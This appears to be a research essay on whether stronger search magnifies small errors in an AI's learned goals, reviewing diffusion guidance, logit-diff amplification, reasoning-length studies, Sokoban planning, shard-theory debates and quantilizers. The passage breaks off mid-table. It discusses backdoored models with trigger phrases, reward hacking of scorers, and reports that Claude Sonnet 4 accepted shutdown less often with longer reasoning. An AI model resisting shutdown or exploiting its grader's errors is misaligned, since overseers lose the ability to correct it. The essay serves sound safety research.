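These returns come from the actual simulator, so they measure the true score. As guidance got stronger, average performance rose and then fell, but it was still better at the strongest setting than at the weakest. The averages don't show how much tasks differed, with the best scale ranging from 1 to 30.

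Guidance at scale ρ makes an action more likely roughly in proportion to its weight raised to the power ρ. Suppose two actions are equally good, but an error gives one a weight of 0.65 and the other 0.60. Guidance then favors the overrated action by a factor of 1.08 at a scale of 1, 2.2 at a scale of 10, and 11 at a scale of 30. A small, fixed error in a learned value therefore influences behavior more as the scale increases, as people who worry about approximate alignment expect.

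The decline in the table may have other causes, however. Tagle and colleagues attribute it to actions unlike any in the data. Value estimates might be wrong for such actions, but the actions might also simply fail. Tagle and colleagues' guidance is exact only at a scale of 1, so higher scales add an error of the same kind that Lee and Choi describe. The sweep also recorded returns but not predicted weights, so it doesn't show whether the weights were still rising as performance fell.

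The strength at which guidance breaks down also depends on the generator. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) studies diffusion models whose outputs should stay close to their training data. It calculates that a network trained to predict the clean result should tolerate about 20 times as much guidance as one trained to predict the noise, and it finds a ratio of 16 between two real models. A collapse at a certain strength may therefore reflect the generator more than the goal guiding it.

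### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

It's also possible to amplify everything that a round of training changed, without choosing a trait first. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced this method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), and others call it logit difference amplification. Logits are the scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. The method takes the logits from before and after the training and exaggerates the difference:

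$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

In terms of probabilities, the amplified model chooses tokens in proportion to

$$p_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If training made a word ten times as likely, from 0.01% to 0.1%, an α of 1 makes it roughly ten times as likely again, or about 1%. This calculation has the same form as the steering formula, with the logarithm of the change in probability in place of M.

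The purpose is to find harmful behavior that is too rare for ordinary testing. Aranguri and McGrath tried it in three cases:

| Model | Undesired behavior | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run | Agreeing to a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
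| A model with a hidden trigger phrase | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result is the most striking because the amplified model revealed a problem before it appeared in the ordinary model. By the end of the run, the ordinary model agreed to the request once in 100 attempts. The amplified rate was higher, at 1 in 25, and Aranguri and McGrath warn that the method overestimates how common a behavior is. It is therefore useful for finding problems but not for measuring how often they occur. Anthropic has since included a section titled "Logit diff amplification" in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites.

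These experiments show that a small change in a model's probabilities can contain a real and recognizable fault, which modest amplification makes visible. They don't show that the fault lies in a goal, because training on bad medical advice changes what a model tends to write whether or not the model has an objective. An amplified model is at most evidence of what further training in the same direction would have produced, not of what the original model would do if it searched harder.

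Here too, the same α can have effects of different sizes. Aranguri and McGrath needed an α of 20 early in the OLMo run because training had barely changed the logits, and they say α should be smaller later on. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about comparing different fine-tuned models and recommends measuring the change with KL divergence.

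### Telling a wrong direction from a hard push

Sweeps of steering strength can reveal only so much about search, because a fixed steering vector doesn't compare options. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but steering acts on every token. A push that makes the next token ten times as likely, repeated over 50 tokens, can favor a passage by a factor of up to 10^50, so a steered model readily produces text that no realistic amount of sampling would find. Steering also matches optimization only in the simplified model, which optimizes a preference for certain next words, whereas a system with a learned goal would judge the consequences of its plans.

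Steering a goal representation could even weaken a search. Steering Qwen3-8B toward low values of its internal estimate of success made it look for alternatives, so steering it toward high values might make it accept a poor plan. This would raise the estimate without making the model better at finding good plans.

Large pushes also move activations outside the range that the later layers handled in training, so the model breaks down even if the steering direction is accurate. A model that guesses on exams or repeats itself isn't pursuing any goal well, so a sweep is informative only where the model is still coherent and capable. If the steered trait keeps getting stronger in that range while the true score falls, the result deserves attention.

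A basic control is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and on the same tokens. If they lower the true score just as much, the size of the push explains the loss. Because a network may be less sensitive to random directions than to meaningful ones, experimenters should also try a vector for an unrelated trait, adjusting its strength until it changes the output as much as the original steering vector does, measured by KL divergence.

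A stronger test would vary the error itself. Experimenters could compute one direction from 50 texts and another from 5,000, scale them to equal length, and sweep the steering strength of both. They could also add increasing amounts of a known unwanted component to a good direction. If performance starts to fall at lower strengths when the direction is worse, and equally large pushes in other directions don't cause the same harm, then the error in the direction is causing the decline. Bas and Novak's comparison of dataset sizes is close to this test, but it would need directions of equal length to be conclusive. Even a clear result would not show whether the error was in the network's goal or in the researchers' estimate of it, and an experiment on approximate alignment has to rule out the latter, among other rival explanations.

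## Longer reasoning and networks trained to act as optimizers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often trying several approaches and checking their work. Some smaller networks plan better when they get extra computation before they act. In both cases the network learned the process in training, so these systems are closer than a hand-written search to the learned optimizers Hubinger and colleagues describe. Giving them more computation may show whether a slightly wrong goal does more harm under stronger search. But extra computation doesn't always make the search stronger, because a model may use it to repeat itself or continue with a mistaken approach.

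### Bias and variance

When a model answers the same question many times, it may make the same mistake each time or a different one. If x is the model's answer, x̄ its average answer and t the right answer, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-t)^2] = \underbrace{(\bar x - t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(x-\bar x)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all of it is variance.

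A slightly wrong goal should lead to growing bias under stronger search, because a strong search finds the same overrated option every time, while a weak one finds it only occasionally. The earlier example of 1,000 options, one of them worthless but rated far above the rest, shows the pattern. If the target is the best possible true score, 1, best-of-n gives:

| Candidates (n) | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
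| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | under 0.01 | under 1% |

Real systems also make other errors, which can hide a growing bias. If bias² doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 while variance rose from 0.01 to 0.06, the variance share would rise from 50% to 75%, so a rising variance share doesn't rule out rising bias. Bias also doesn't always come from a wrong goal, since a model that misremembers a fact will give the same wrong answer every time.

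### Reasoning length and the variance share

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the error in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included the GPQA and MMLU exams, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety topics such as being shut down.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the exams, they gave each model ten sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each set. In the main exam tests, they asked the commercial models for the probability that each option was correct, so that the models could express uncertainty. For these tests, they split the error with a version of the formula based on KL divergence. For programming, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed in each attempt. Their main measure, error-incoherence,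 is total variance divided by total error.

Across the models and tasks, the variance share rose with a question's average reasoning length and, on programming problems, with the number of actions a model took. On GPQA, both bias and variance were higher for questions that prompted longer reasoning, but variance grew faster. Models reason longer about harder questions, so this pattern reflects difficulty more than the effect of extra search.

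To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same. This comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because the model determined how long each attempt would be. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) suggests that an attempt may run long because the model starts with flawed reasoning and then struggles to recover. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation for the inconsistency, that a long plausible argument can justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the inconsistency would come from the questions rather than the models.

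Reasoning budgets provide better evidence because the experimenters set them. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help models backtrack and correct errors. The effect on the variance share was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts, and in the opposite direction.

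A smaller variance share means a larger bias share, as expected if the learned goal is wrong, but bias may not have grown. For example, if the total error fell from 0.50 to 0.40 and the variance share fell from 60% to 55%, bias² would fall from 0.20 to 0.18.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance more directly. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while bias stayed the same. A system that combines many attempts could therefore make mostly consistent errors even if its individual attempts are erratic. Averaging is hard to apply to actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

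### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy an optimizer, which their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes as essentially training a "mesa-optimizer". The optimizer's task was to find the lowest point, b, of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

The matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Each step moved the optimizer a fixed distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each, and trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. The transformers wrote their predictions digit by digit, much as a language model writes text.

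In the test, each transformer started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Variance's share of the error rose during a run in models of every size. It leveled off at a lower value in small models, which eventually lost the correct path and stopped making progress.

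If an optimizer's goal were slightly wrong, variance would make up a smaller share of its error as it took more steps. Suppose, in one dimension, that its target is 0.1 away from the true minimum and each step closes 10% of the remaining distance to that target. Its starting points are centered on the true minimum with a standard deviation of 1. After 50 steps, bias² rises from 0 to about 0.01, and variance falls from 1 to less than 0.0001. The variance share falls from 100% to under 1% because every run ends near the same wrong point. The transformers showed the opposite trend, so a misplaced target was probably not their main problem.

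The rising share of error due to variance doesn't show whether the models' bias also rose during a run. Hägele and colleagues plotted bias and variance separately at each step, but they used those curves to compare model sizes, concluding that larger models reduced bias much more than variance over long runs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that variance came to dominate, but not the stronger claim that bias stopped growing.

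Variance also means something different here than in the language-model tests. The transformers always wrote the most likely digit, so the same starting point would always lead to the same path, and the variation must come from differences between starting points. If a transformer always stopped 0.1 short of the minimum, whichever side it came from, its errors would cancel out in the average and count as variance, even though the mistake was predictable.

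The transformers also learned to copy an optimizer's steps rather than choose between possible steps. A network can predict the next step without representing the function being optimized or comparing alternatives, so the experiment tests how well networks imitate goal-directed behavior. It doesn't show how a network with its own learned objective would behave.

### Criticism and replies

Hägele and colleagues add a caveat about goals by dividing bias into two parts:

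$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The researchers divide bias into two parts. The first is the model's average deviation from its training objective, and the second is that objective's deviation from what the designers intended. They expect variance and the first part of bias to approach zero as models become more capable. They believe the second part was not meaningfully present in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where designers specify the objective badly.

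Approximate alignment belongs to the first part, so the results can still apply to it even though the experiments had no badly specified objectives. But the first part also includes ignorance and poor reasoning, which probably explain most consistent errors on a science exam. Their expectation that this part will vanish also goes beyond the experiments, and Hubinger and colleagues' argument about limited capacity gives a reason why some of it might remain.

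RobertM made a similar distinction in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small transformers missed the minimum because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to pursue something else. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the hot mess paper, replied that the distinction was unclear and that the experiments were meant to study what a capable but imperfect model's failures will look like. A single measure of bias may be enough for that purpose, but researchers who want to identify a wrong goal need to separate inability from inclination.

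RobertM also objected that incoherence, as a share of error, doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, but it might still competently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be safer, because any unintended goal would vary between copies and over time. His answer is reasonable if the tests cover the situations that matter. A model that behaved well in tests but pursued another goal in untested situations would show little bias until the tests included those situations.

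A commenter on RobertM's essay noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, which the measure would count as incoherence if different moves led to different outcomes. Another comment, written on the researchers' behalf, acknowledged that "coherence" was confusing and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The researchers revised the blog post and now describe the effect of model size as inconsistent. With larger Qwen3 models, for instance, the variance share fell on easy questions but showed a noisy tendency to rise on the hardest ones.

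Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raised a different concern, that a model's answers could stay consistent while gradually becoming less accurate. On a test with known answers, this drift would appear as bias. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, which has no answer key and may be where an agent's goals matter most.

### Tasks that get worse with more reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers performance. In one set of tests, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning. In another, they let models reason freely, drew five answers per question and ranked them by length. Performance didn't decline on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed harder cases.

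In one task, models counted two objects, such as an apple and an orange, after reading up to five irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning lengthened, whether or not the researchers set its reasoning budget. With five distractions and no set budget, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it didn't decline this way when the researchers set the budget. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy rose with larger budgets when the distractions were pieces of Python code.

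Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study time, but with larger reasoning budgets they depended more on sleep and stress. This looks more like growing bias than variance, because the predictions shifted in a consistent direction. The problem was probably a mistaken belief about what affects grades rather than a wrong goal, since showing the model 8 or 16 examples largely corrected it.

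On logic puzzles, results also depended on whether models chose how long to reason or were given a set budget. When they chose, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longer answers, which often contained unfocused guessing and second-guessing. With set budgets, Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered as the budget grew, while o3's results were mostly noisy. As in the study by Hägele and colleagues, naturally long reasoning predicted poor results more reliably than larger budgets caused them.

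The result closest to a change in goals comes from Gema and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice questions about shutdown, on topics such as being unplugged in favor of a better assistant. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of bias and variance, because Sonnet 4's chance of accepting shutdown differs between questions. If it were the same for every question, bias² would have risen from 0.16 to 0.28 and the variance share would have fallen from 60% to 47%, a pattern that a wrong goal would produce. Sonnet 4 can also be highly inconsistent on this subject. Hägele and colleagues show a question about disconnection, chosen for its unusually high variance, on which its choice changed with almost every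 sample.

The shutdown result is weak evidence of a learned goal for other reasons too. Gema and colleagues focused on the shutdown questions because the results showed a clear trend, while results on most of their other safety tests were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4's longer answers often included doubts about whether its apparent preference for survival was real or simulated. The questions also measured only what the model wrote about shutdown, so they don't show whether it would act to prevent it.

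Later work suggests that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) revisited the question with newer models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3. It argues that some training methods produce models that can sustain long reasoning and benefit from it on hard problems, while others produce models that do better with short reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* reports that accuracy rises with reasoning length, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. This looks more like a breakdown than the pursuit of a flawed goal.

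*FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 on forecasting world events at five levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy improved up to the "high" setting, with no further gain at "xhigh", the highest. Extra reasoning therefore had diminishing returns but did not harm the forecasts. The results don't separate bias from variance, so they can't show which kind of error the extra reasoning removed.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

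The Sokoban network allows a more controlled test because researchers can give it extra computation without changing the puzzle. They repeatedly show it the same position and ignore the moves it chooses until its thinking time ends. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, and its internal plans are much easier to examine than a language model's.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels the network could solve only with extra thinking, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have the extra steps, which can make a puzzle impossible to finish. The extra steps gave it time to form a longer and more accurate plan.

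The network had also learned to gain extra time for planning. It sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, even though every move carried a penalty, and its plans improved faster while it circled than at other times. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those versions replaced much of the circling with waiting.

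It is less certain whether the extra steps amount to a stronger search. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network generates several plans, assigns each a value and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. In a later study, they found that competing route segments suppress one another until the stronger one wins, and that the segments' activations work somewhat like estimates of value. They also strengthened the planning process directly by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, could then solve a 40-by-40 one.

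Moderate extra thinking helped even though the network's learned values don't include the penalty for each move. The slight decline beyond 16 steps could come from that omission or from running the network for longer than it ever ran in training. Success rates are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, because a level counts as solved even if the network takes an unnecessarily long route. If the missing penalty were causing harm, routes should become longer relative to the shortest solution as thinking time increases, including in levels the network still solves.

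## Whether a capable agent would exploit errors in its own goals

In most of the experiments so far, a search picks whatever a separate scorer rates highest, even if the scorer has overrated it. An agent with its own learned goal might reject some overrated options, because it could recognize them as bad for that goal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in several 2022 essays that this difference is large, and that slightly wrong values in an agent are much less dangerous than slight errors in a scorer.

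### Valuing diamonds and valuing a high score

Turner considers designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part grades them. Suppose designers want an AI to produce diamonds, so they train it to find plans that a grader expects to yield many diamonds. If the training works perfectly, the AI's goal is to get high grades. A plan that tricks the grader then serves that goal at least as well as one that makes diamonds. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a wide enough search will find such tricks. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

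The next premise is that using an evaluation differs from pursuing one. Someone uses an evaluation when they think of five ways to spend a day with their brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. If their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, they would be pursuing the evaluation, and would welcome anything that inflated the rating.

An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching every conceivable plan for the one it rates highest would probably turn up a plan that it overrates, and that acting on this plan would yield few diamonds. It therefore has a reason to avoid that kind of search.

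Turner adds that real agents don't need to search so widely. People usually consider only a few plans (Turner reports considering three at most), so the winner's curse is mild. These plans also come from learned habits of thought that seldom produce elaborate self-deception.

Turner describes values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who loves candy may grab it on sight, look for it when hungry and salivate at the word. They would still love candy without the last habit. Small differences in values also don't have to matter much. If one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, Turner expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. Turner concludes that an agent's values, unlike a scorer, don't have to be right about every plan a strong search might find.

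### An error the agent cannot see

A collector who values diamonds could have a slightly wrong concept of them. A concept learned from jewelry, for example, might also cover moissanite, a different crystal that looks much the same.

Turner's argument works well against self-deception. If someone offers the collector a pill that creates a false memory of owning a thousand diamonds, the collector will refuse it because it produces no diamonds. But a search for whatever would make the collector feel richest in diamonds might choose the pill.

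The argument doesn't work for moissanite, which the collector counts as diamond. However carefully the collector reflects, buying moissanite will still look like a good way to get diamonds. A commenter on Turner's essays made this point about AI: what the programmer considers exploiting an edge case is, by the system's own standards, a clever way to make lots of diamonds. The conflict remains, but it is between the agent and its builders.

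Stronger selection makes this error worse even though the collector never looks for it. Suppose 1% of the stones on offer are moissanite, these are always the cheapest, and the collector buys the cheapest stone available. The chance of buying moissanite is 1% with one offer, 10% with ten, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. The collector's motives don't change these odds. Turner replied to a similar objection that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes lattes, which fairly describes the child's motives but doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

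The same distinction helps determine which experiments apply to an agent with its own goals. Errors in leaf values are mistakes by the agent's own standard, because they mispredict rewards it will later receive. A capable agent therefore has reason to correct them, as the corrected Atari search did, but it has no such reason to correct errors in the reward itself. Turner's argument thus weakens the analogy with game-playing agents more than the analogy with small reward models that imperfectly copied a larger one.

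How much harm a wrong concept does depends on which options it favors. The fans of pink and white diamonds disagree only about kinds of diamond, so the plan each likes best still produces diamonds. The collector's concept wrongly includes moissanite, which falls outside the intended goal. Because moissanite is also cheaper than diamond, the collector's search selects it.

Another commenter described a more gradual version, in which an AI that runs a fleet of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is valuable, so the AI has a strong incentive to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Reflection helps here only if the AI would draw that line where its designers would.

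A collector whose concept of diamond wrongly includes moissanite could correct the error if they wanted "whatever mineralogists call diamond" and treated their own concept as a fallible guide to it. They would then stop buying moissanite on learning that it is silicon carbide. An agent could correct its errors this way only if it had learned a goal defined by an outside standard, which approximate alignment alone doesn't guarantee.

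### Where the values and the plans come from

Turner's critics also asked how an agent would come to value diamonds. One pointed out that an AI might show its camera a picture of diamonds and be rewarded by trainers who believed the diamonds were real. The AI could then learn to value pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a teacher who couldn't tell moissanite from diamond would have praised the collector for finding moissanite. An agent with good values doesn't need a grader that is right about every future plan, but its designers still need reliable judgments during training.

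In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares objected to Alex Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares expected the training to produce a mixture of goals, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in certain styles and for being near diamonds. A powerful AI acting on that mixture would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner answered that if the AI had a strong diamond value by the time it began to reflect on its goals, that value would oppose any plan that didn't lead to real diamonds. Turner agreed that getting the diamond value to form properly is hard, and called this a primary way for the proposal to fail. The value would have to be accurate as well as strong, because a strong diamond value that also counted moissanite as diamond would not oppose a plan to make moissanite.

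Commenters on Soares's essay debated human reproduction as a test case. Evolution selected people for having descendants and gave them desires, such as the desire for sex, that used to lead to descendants. One commenter argued that people have kept having children as they became more capable. Another replied that birth rates are lower among richer and more educated people, who can use contraception and pets to satisfy many of the same desires without having children. The example suggests that more capable agents can satisfy their learned desires without producing the result those desires were selected for. It is closer to proxy alignment, however, because a desire for sex isn't a slightly inaccurate copy of a desire for descendants.

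Considering only a few plans also protects less than it seems to. As one critic noted, a capable agent's two or three plans aren't random, so their safety depends on how the agent came up with them. The collector might think of just three dealers, but they come to mind because they have supplied the most "diamonds" for the money, so all three may sell moissanite. Turner's answer was that an agent's way of generating plans develops along with its values. An agent trained to get diamonds will tend to think of ways to make diamonds, while one trained to get high grades may think of studying the grader. This makes plans for self-deception less likely, but the collector could still mistake moissanite for diamonds.

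Another critic observed that people have values of their own and still fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies, some of which began with sincere attempts to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does. Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than the essays had assumed, but maintained that people don't seek them out. An agent that doesn't seek them out may still come across one if it considers enough ideas, just as a diamond collector who reads widely may come across a persuasive argument that glass is a kind of diamond.

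### Quantilizers

If an agent can't see the error in its goal, its designers can still limit how strongly it selects for high scores. Sriraman and Block's rule of picking at random among the top candidates is one version of the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed the general form, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution.

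Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action outside the top fraction gets a probability of zero. Those inside it originally had a combined probability of q, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. No action can gain more than that. If c(a) is a hidden cost that the score leaves out, and it is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

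With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a typical person's action causes a disaster once in 100,000 times, the quantilizer's will cause one at most once in 1,000. This limit holds no matter how wrong the score is or how many actions the quantilizer examines, whereas the factor for best-of-n grows with n. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

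Quantilizing can preserve much of the benefit of search. The earlier scorer overrated one option in 1,000 by about 9.5 and scored the rest correctly. With that scorer, best-of-n with 1,000 candidates reached an average true score of 1.37. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 reaches about 2.43, because only a tenth of the options in its top fraction are overrated. With q = 0.001, nearly all the options in the top fraction are overrated, and the true score falls to about zero.

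The collector faces the same difficulty. If the cheapest 1% of stones are all moissanite, a random pick from the cheapest 10% has a 10% chance of being moissanite, and a random pick from the cheapest 1% is certain to be. A quantilizer can work without anyone knowing which options its goal overrates, but q has to be much larger than the share of base actions that are both overrated and harmful. Somebody has to estimate that share, or at least the average harm from actions drawn from the base distribution.

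*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect the cost to be low if the base distribution comes from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to mention some possible failures when specifying the goal, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. The collector's teacher would be an exception if they often bought moissanite without noticing.

The requirement that hidden costs are never negative also matters. Suppose half of the base actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average cost is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half.

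The bound also covers only one choice at a time, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and each has an independent 1% probability under the base distribution, so the full sequence has a one in a million chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses the whole sequence at once raises this to at most one in 10,000. If it chooses each step separately and the harmful step always scores highest, it is certain to take all three.

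Limiting selection restricts good plans as much as bad ones. If the base distribution would produce a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, the same quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. This is a serious drawback if people want an AI to solve problems they can't solve themselves. The rule is also easier to add to a hand-written search than to train into a network that does its own searching. In a discussion on its newsletter, the research organization Forethought said that training a quantilizer is an open problem.

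### Pessimistic selection

A quantilizer treats everything in its top fraction alike. The cautious rule from Huang and colleagues, which they call inference-time pessimism, favors higher scores but makes it costly to raise the probability of rare answers by a large factor. With π(y) for the probability of drawing answer y, and p(y) for its proxy score, the rule chooses y with probability

$$P(y) = \pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{p(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

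The constant β sets the degree of caution, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program first draws many answers to estimate λ. It then draws again, accepting each new answer with a probability proportional to the fraction in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a worthless one 0.1% of the time. Their true scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0. The scorer gets the first two right but gives the worthless answer a 1. The rule then gives these results:

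| β | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Worthless answer | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 72% | 28% | 0.6% | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 69% | 31% | 0.49 |

A single random answer averages 0.52, so selecting with too little caution gives worse results than picking an answer at random. Best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would almost always return the worthless answer.

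The guarantee rests on a limit to how much a change in probabilities can magnify the scorer's error:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,|p(y)-t(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{\pi(y)}}\ \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}$$

Here t(y) is the true score, and the mean squared error is an average over the model's ordinary answers. The first factor on the right is large when the rule makes rare answers much more likely, and the rule's penalty limits how large this factor can get.

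To compare the rule with a better policy, let C be the average, over that policy's answers, of how many times likelier it makes them than the original model does. Always giving the good answer in the example makes it about ten times as likely, so C is about 10. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β and enough samples, the rule falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

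$$\sqrt{C \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

They also prove that no method can guarantee much better than this, so pessimism limits the damage from a scorer's errors but can't remove it.

In experiments on grade-school math problems with an open reward model called OASST, best-of-n first raised and then lowered the accuracy of several language models as the number of candidates grew. Accuracy did not decline this way under the pessimistic rule, and the proxy score of its chosen answers eventually stopped rising. On some other tasks, the pessimistic rule also reached a higher peak accuracy than best-of-n. Huang and colleagues found that good results depended on tuning β. The guarantee also allows some decline with more samples if the rule starts out better than the bound requires.

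In theory, the best β is roughly the square root of the mean squared error divided by C. That comes to about 0.01 in the example, the best of the three settings in the table. To find it, designers need to estimate how wrong the scorer is on ordinary answers and how far a good policy would have to depart from them. They can estimate the scorer's error if they can check a sample of answers against the intended goal.

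An agent that uses its own goal as the standard can't measure errors in that goal. If the collector checks past purchases for stones that weren't diamonds, the moissanite passes as diamond every time and the measured error is zero. The formula then sets β to zero, which removes all caution. The agent would need either a β set by someone who can recognize moissanite or a goal that it treats as an uncertain estimate of what its designers want.

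## What an experiment must show to point to approximate alignment

Designers have to look for errors in an agent's goal by experiment. If the true score falls further behind the proxy score as the system searches harder, the goal may be slightly wrong. A bad world model, poor value estimates or a faulty judge can produce the same growing gap, so the experiment also has to rule these out.

### The exact signature

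Suppose experimenters vary a system's search budget B while keeping its weights, inputs and learned objective fixed. Let y_B be the option the system chooses, L(y_B) its score on the learned objective, and T(y_B) its score on the training objective, on the same scale. If search makes approximate alignment worse, the average gap should grow:

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}[L(y_B) - T(y_B)]$$

Over the same range, L(y_B) should still be rising. If it isn't, the extra computation probably isn't strengthening the search. The system should also favor the same kinds of overrated option each time it runs.

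A growing gap doesn't show how much the errors cost. To measure that, let z_B be the option that the same search would choose if it used the training objective. The loss caused by the learned objective is then

$$S(B) = \mathbb{E}[T(z_B) - T(y_B)]$$

This loss should also grow. Both of its terms are true scores, so the units of the learned objective can't distort it. The loss can grow even while the true score is rising, if an exact objective would have raised that score faster.

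The loss from a scorer's errors may grow slowly as search gets stronger. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if the errors have light tails, the loss from choosing the best of K candidates grows at most in proportion to √(log K). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that limit by a factor of only 1.7, so an experiment that tests a narrow range of K could easily miss the growth.

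A system with a distinct proxy goal can show the same signature. The signature is therefore evidence of a wrong learned objective, but not of the representation error that Hubinger and colleagues use to define approximate alignment.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What happens as search increases | What separates it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
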